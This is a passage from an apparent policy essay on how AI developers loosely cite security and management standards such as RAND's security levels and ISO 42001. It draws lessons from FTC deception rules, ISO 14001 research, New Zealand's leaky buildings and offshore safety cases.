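| Grenfell Tower products | British and European fire tests | Results for other walls, foams or panel shapes | Hidden, or in small print | Certifiers who relied on the manufacturers | Combustible products on tall buildings |
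| Medical devices and aircraft | Consensus standards; FAA rules | Everything except named clauses | A submission or public memorandum | FDA, FAA or EASA | Approval where the evidence was good enough; MCAS slipped through undeclared |

Several of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often loose citation does harm. Research on other standards and regulations gives a better idea of that.

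### Does loose citation weaken a standard for everyone?

A standard's name loses value when organisations can use it without doing the work. Suppose ten developers announce that they have reached RAND SL3, but only four have adopted RAND's measures and the other six have adopted only its goal. A reader who sees just the label and assumes that a developer has the measures will be right 40 per cent of the time. The four developers with the measures have paid for larger security teams and faster updates, but they get no more credit than the other six. Some of them may decide next year that the measures aren't worth the money, which would make the label even less informative.

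The best evidence on whether this happens comes from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which more than 300,000 organisations had adopted by the mid-2010s. Like ISO 42001, it is a management system standard, and each company sets its own environmental objectives. Management researchers have long suspected that some companies get certified to improve their reputation and then ignore the system in daily work. They call this "decoupling" or symbolic adoption.

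One way to test this is to compare the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and to measure how thoroughly the certified ones follow the standard. In one such comparison, certified facilities as a group did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Facilities that followed the standard thoroughly did perform better, but those that followed it poorly performed no differently from uncertified ones. Outsiders could therefore infer very little about a facility's pollution from its certification alone.

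Other research has found real gains. Among more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major polluters, those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than those without, after allowing for their earlier emissions and compliance records. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs did not.

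These results conflict less than they seem to. If the benefit depends on how seriously a company takes the standard, the average benefit will vary with the mix of careful and careless companies in each sample. Some of the gains probably also come from selection, since well-run companies are more likely both to seek a certificate and to pollute less. Much of the research on ISO 14001 is also limited because it uses similar methods, covers a few countries, and concentrates on the benefits.

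Symbolic adoption therefore seems to damage the label much more than the content. ISO 14001 still worked for the facilities that implemented it carefully, even though others did not. Likewise, a developer that follows RAND's list gets the same protection from it however loosely its competitors use the term "SL3". But the developer may find it harder to convince anyone that it has done more than its competitors.

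The label is probably even easier to dilute in AI than in environmental management, because ISO 14001 at least has auditors. But few developers cite RAND's levels at all, and Google and Anthropic both qualify their references. There is little sign yet that "SL3" has lost its meaning among specialists. The driving levels are a clearer example of dilution, since two suppliers were using "Level 2+" for different things within about a year.

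More precise shared terms would help. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, grouped criticisms of AI developers' frameworks under three headings: they are too vague, too narrow, and too hard to verify from outside. He proposed that bodies such as ISO and NIST draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it became dangerous. Developers could adopt the list by reference. This would make their frameworks easier to compare, but only if developers used the list's definitions instead of citing it and keeping their own.

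Pistillo also quotes a useful test from the British government, which recommended defining risk thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Most of the 110 requirements for defence contractors would do fairly well on this test, but "Security Level 2+" would do badly because two competent inspectors could disagree about whether the same insider-risk team was good enough.

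### What a reasonable reader would take away

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has decades of experience with claims that are defensible word by word but leave a false impression. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out what it has to find before it calls a practice deceptive:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. Nobody has to prove that it actually misled anyone.
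- It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. A company isn't liable for every foolish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
- It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

The agency judges an advertisement by its overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading.

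The FTC staff guide *.com Disclosures* (2013) explains how to qualify an advertising claim. Advertisers should put the qualification in the claim itself where practical, and otherwise the closer to the claim the better. A disclosure can limit a claim but can't correct a false one, so if the small print contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim. The guide requires no particular font size or position, because the test is whether readers get the information.

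These rules are for marketing, and a safety framework isn't an advertisement, though business customers may well read one before they buy. It is uncertain how far the FTC would apply its test to a framework, but the test is still a good way to judge whether a citation is fair to its readers.

Google's footnote does reasonably well. The main text partly qualifies the claim by saying that the levels indicate "goals/principles", and the footnote limits the claim further without contradicting it. The tables don't tie Google's security levels to RAND's, although the one on CBRN weapons mentions a RAND attacker class. The footnote's weakness is its placement, since a reader who already knows that the levels correspond to RAND's can look one up in a table without seeing the footnote.

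Anthropic's "roughly in line with RAND SL4" puts the qualification right next to the level, where readers will easily see it. But "roughly" conveys only that there may be some difference, and the reader can't tell whether a measure or a benchmark is missing. When the FTC restated its policy in the Federal Register (2016), it wrote that advertisers must disclose necessary qualifications "prominently and unambiguously". "Roughly" meets only the first requirement, and Google's footnote, which is clear but easy to miss, meets only the second. Anthropic's phrase probably misleads few people about the company's own security, because it is advice to the whole industry.

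"Informed by" is harder to fault than "aligned with" because few reasonable readers would take it as a promise to meet every requirement. Some readers will take "aligned with" to mean conformity, and under the FTC guidance an advertiser needs evidence for every reasonable interpretation of a claim. A current ISO 27001 certificate provides that evidence for the systems in its scope, but borrowing the standard's vocabulary does not.

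A dental software case shows how the FTC handles a loose reference to a standard. The FTC (2016) alleged that Henry Schein Practice Solutions told dentists its software provided industry-standard encryption, even though the company knew the software masked data with a less complex method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends. The company agreed to pay $250,000 and to tell every customer who bought the software during the period in question that it did not provide industry-standard encryption. The FTC later made the order final.

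The phrase "industry-standard" in the company's marketing was enough to get it into trouble, even without a citation to a specific NIST document, because in context the phrase suggested a particular level of protection and helped dentists believe that they were meeting their legal duties to patients. But the case was easier than most AI cases would be, because there was an obvious standard to compare the software with, the company allegedly knew that the software fell short, and customers relied on the claim when they bought it.

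### Expert readers and everyone else

The FTC judges a claim by its effect on the intended audience. It would consider a drug advertisement for doctors in light of what doctors know, and a supposed cure marketed to the terminally ill in light of how vulnerable they are. This test is hard to apply to a safety framework because its readers include security specialists, regulators, journalists and corporate customers.

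The readers most likely to be misled by "SL3" are probably those who know that RAND is respected and that level 3 is meant to be demanding, but don't know that each level has two parts, a goal and a benchmark. Specialists who know this will look for which one the developer means. Readers who have never heard of RAND will conclude very little from the term, correctly or incorrectly.

The dentists were readers of this kind. They were professionals with legal duties to protect data, but few would have known how to check an encryption method. David Jones, the council officer who misunderstood "limited combustibility" when he certified K15, was another. Such readers depend on summaries written by specialists, and a specialist who understands an exclusion can still mislead them by leaving it out. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and a survey of how different readers interpret "aligned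 with RAND SL3" would be better evidence.

### Certificates and seals

Certificates raise a separate problem, because readers may think that a genuine one covers more than it does. The FTC's guidance on environmental marketing, in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, describes an invented certifier, EarthSmart, which tests products for the chemicals they give off during use. A product that passes carries a seal with a picture of a globe. The certificate is accurate, but people are likely to think the seal means that the product is good for the environment in general. The maker can fix this by adding that the certificate covers only chemical emissions during use.

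Anthropic's description of its ISO 42001 certificate as part of the "independent validation of our risk frameworks" has a similar weakness. Anthropic could fix it by adding a sentence saying that the certificate covers how the company manages AI risks and that the auditor did not judge whether any model is safe.

Other examples in the eCFR guidance concern who awards a seal and whether they are independent. A company that awards a seal to its own product must say so clearly. A company that displays an association's logo because it is a member must make clear that the association did not evaluate the product. A company may pay a certifier a reasonable fee, since consumers expect this. But a seal that appears independent is deceptive if industry members can veto changes to the criteria, even when outsiders hold most of the certifier's board seats. The founders of the Appia Foundation could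 consider this last example as they turn AI standards into criteria for assessing companies like their own.

The guidance covers only environmental claims and isn't legally binding, but the FTC has used it. In September 2015, FTC staff wrote to five providers of environmental seals and 32 businesses that displayed them, warning that the seals might be deceptive, according to the law-firm note *“Green” Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015).

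### The case for goals, and New Zealand's leaky buildings

A rule that sets a goal and leaves the method open has advantages. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, surveyed what researchers expected of such rules. Companies can choose cheaper or better methods, have more reason to innovate, and don't have to follow a rule that makes no sense in their situation. But officials may apply the rule inconsistently, companies may find it harder to know what will satisfy them, and enforcement may cost the government more. May thought only the extra flexibility and the potential savings for companies were fairly predictable, and that the rest depended on how a government designed and ran the system.

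New Zealand designed its system badly. Its Building Act 1991 replaced detailed building rules with broad objectives. Developers could choose whether the local council or a private certifier decided if a building complied. The act did not require anyone to inspect buildings during construction. From the mid-1990s, rain began getting into homes with new kinds of stucco-like cladding and rotting their timber frames.

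According to May, councils and certifiers couldn't tell whether the new cladding would perform and had little guidance from the national authority. Some councils were also reluctant to be strict because they wanted development. Since developers could choose whichever council area or certifier suited them, approval standards fell in a "race to the bottom". Many certifiers were poorly trained, and insurers eventually stopped covering them, which put many out of business.

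*Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) gives cost estimates ranging from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000. In one Auckland complex of 61 townhouses, the price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about $420,000 after the defects came to light, a total loss of some $26 million. Owners generally can't sue more than ten years after the faulty work, and many defects take longer than that to appear. Builders had told an official review that better flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints, would have added little to construction costs.

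Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) observed in *Weathertight buildings* that many people regard the affair as the classic example of how not to regulate by goals. May was less willing to blame the goals themselves. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more detailed. Vancouver stopped its use until the building code addressed the problem, and American manufacturers faced class actions. New Zealand differed in how long the problem grew before anyone dealt with it. Two official reviews criticised the country's system but still supported regulation by goals. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the replacement regime of 2004 as "still performance-based but more conservative".

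May's explanation is persuasive, though the comparison with other countries can't prove it. It also makes the New Zealand case more worrying for AI than a failure of self-regulation would be. New Zealand had outside checkers, but they failed because they lacked the skill to judge new methods and because the developers they were judging could take their business elsewhere. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that news of failures reached the people who could change the rules too slowly from local authorities, and that it was unclear who should analyse those failures.

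### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

Britain's offshore oil industry had the opposite history. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that the industry's detailed rules encouraged companies to comply with the text instead of thinking about the risks on each platform. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, the government moved to a system based on goals.

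Since the 1990s, the operator of each installation has had to write a "safety case", a document that identifies the major hazards and shows how the operator will reduce the risks to the lowest reasonably practicable level. The operator chooses the methods, but the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), decides whether to accept the document. Operating an installation without an accepted safety case became illegal at the end of November 1995.

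The results look good, although the evidence is weaker than the regime's reputation suggests. Acheampong and colleagues examined leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions, from 1995 to 2011. They found a significant decline after allowing for factors such as the age, type and location of installations. Energy Voice put the decline at an average of 3.2 per cent a year. If that rate compounded, leaks would have fallen by about 40 per cent over the period (0.968^16 is about 0.59).

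Energy Voice attributed the fall to the safety case regime, but the data start when the regime was already in place. Without earlier years or a similar group of installations outside the regime, it is hard to separate its effects from those of better technology and the shock of the disaster. In 1995, regulators estimated that the average worker's individual risk had fallen by about 70 per cent. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* noted that this estimate rested on a sample of the operators' own figures.

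Interviews with managers give some idea of what the regime itself changed. In a survey of 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen inquiry's report. Managers generally supported the regime but complained about paperwork, and some feared that new supporting rules would bring back prescription. The regime was not a cheap alternative to detailed rules, since complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

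Operators in both countries could choose their own methods. In Britain, however, each installation needed a specific written argument that the regulator, HSE, had to accept, and an operator who disliked HSE's decision couldn't look for a more lenient regulator. The operator also had to turn goals into particular equipment, procedures and people before HSE could accept the argument.

American meat plants fall somewhere between the two. Since the late 1990s they have had to identify where contamination could occur and write their own controls. According to May, government inspectors tested meat for salmonella against an enforceable limit, but plants did their own E. coli testing against unenforceable criteria, and inspectors mainly checked that the tests took place. Inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at one ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company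 recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak. One plant doesn't discredit the system, but an ISO 42001 audit, like the E. coli inspections, looks mainly at whether a company follows its process.

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google already writes a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, to support its assessment of safeguards against misuse and misalignment. An internal governance body decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework cites RAND on the security of model weights, but doesn't describe an equivalent document for that area. Pistillo wants developers to commit to safety cases at set points in development. The offshore experience supports that, but much of the value of safety cases there probably came from a regulator who could refuse to accept them.

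### Google's footnote as a declared departure

Google could keep its flexibility and still tell readers much more. When an aircraft maker declares a departure to a regulator, it identifies the clause, the reason, the substitute and who judged the substitute, and a footnote has room for all four. The example footnote below is for security level 3, which Google recommends for models that substantially speed up AI research. The two RAND measures in it are real, but the review and Google's reasons, substitutes and figures are invented.

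> "Security level 3" means the goal and the measures of SL3 in RAND's 2024 report, with two exceptions. RAND asks for a security team of at least 5 per cent of all staff. Most of our staff have nothing to do with model weights, so we keep at least 150 security specialists working only on the systems that hold them. RAND suggests installing critical updates on production systems within seven days. Ours need longer testing, so we allow 14 days but cut an affected system off from outside networks within 24 hours. An outside security firm, which we name in our annual report, examined both substitutes in March 2026. It accepted the first, but accepted the second only for systems it had seen us cut off in a test.

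In the real footnote, by contrast, Google excludes all of RAND's measures without naming any replacement, and Google itself judges whether its security is adequate.

The invented footnote is also consistent with RAND's caveat, because the security team has departed from the list only twice and gave its reasons. A critic could argue that 150 specialists are too few, or that nobody can cut off a production system within a day. An employee who knew the true number was 90 could report the discrepancy. Google could also follow the FTC's advice on placement by changing its table entry to "Security level 3 (RAND SL3, with two exceptions)".

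But this is a much bigger promise than the one Google makes now, and Google couldn't make it just by rewording the text. It would first have to compare its practice with RAND's whole list. If it departed from 30 measures instead of two, it would need an appendix rather than a footnote to list them. If it had good reasons to reject the whole list, it could say so and offer the results of outside attempts to steal the weights as a substitute.

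### Would the detail help attackers?

One objection to listing exceptions is that thieves could use the list to find weaknesses. A company gives little away by confirming that it follows a measure on RAND's public list, but admitting that it doesn't follow one can expose a weakness. If attackers know that Google allows 14 days for critical updates, they know roughly how long a newly discovered flaw may remain usable.

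The two exceptions in the example aren't equally sensitive, however. A thief probably wouldn't benefit from knowing that Google counts its security staff differently from RAND, so Google could publish that exception in full. For the other, it could write that it uses a different update schedule with compensating controls, and give the dates and methods only to the reviewer. Readers would then know what kind of exception it was and that someone outside the company had looked at it.

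The FTC's guidance on seals suggests a sensible rule for where to disclose exceptions. In one example in the eCFR text, a certifier has evaluated 35 environmental attributes of a window cleaner. The maker can put the details on a website if the wording on the bottle is enough to prevent a false impression. By the same reasoning, a framework should state beside its claim that an exception exists, but the technical detail can go elsewhere, including somewhere confidential.

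If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google already aims to share relevant information with government authorities, subject to conditions about confidentiality and security. This information may include its plans for reducing the risk. Extending this to a routine review of weight security would be a considerable step, because Google now offers it only in such serious cases, but the practical obstacles to sharing the information would be much the same.

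Confidential review has drawbacks. The reviewer's files would be worth stealing, so the most sensitive checks might have to take place on Google's premises. The public would have to trust a judgement it couldn't examine, and New Zealand's certifiers show that outside judges can be incompetent or too easy to replace. It would help to publish the reviewer's name, who chose it, what it examined and any exception it rejected, which would reveal little about the defences to a thief. It would help more if a government body chose the reviewer, or if several developers had to use the same one, since a reviewer who had seen two companies' defences could tell whether their "level 3" meant the same thing.
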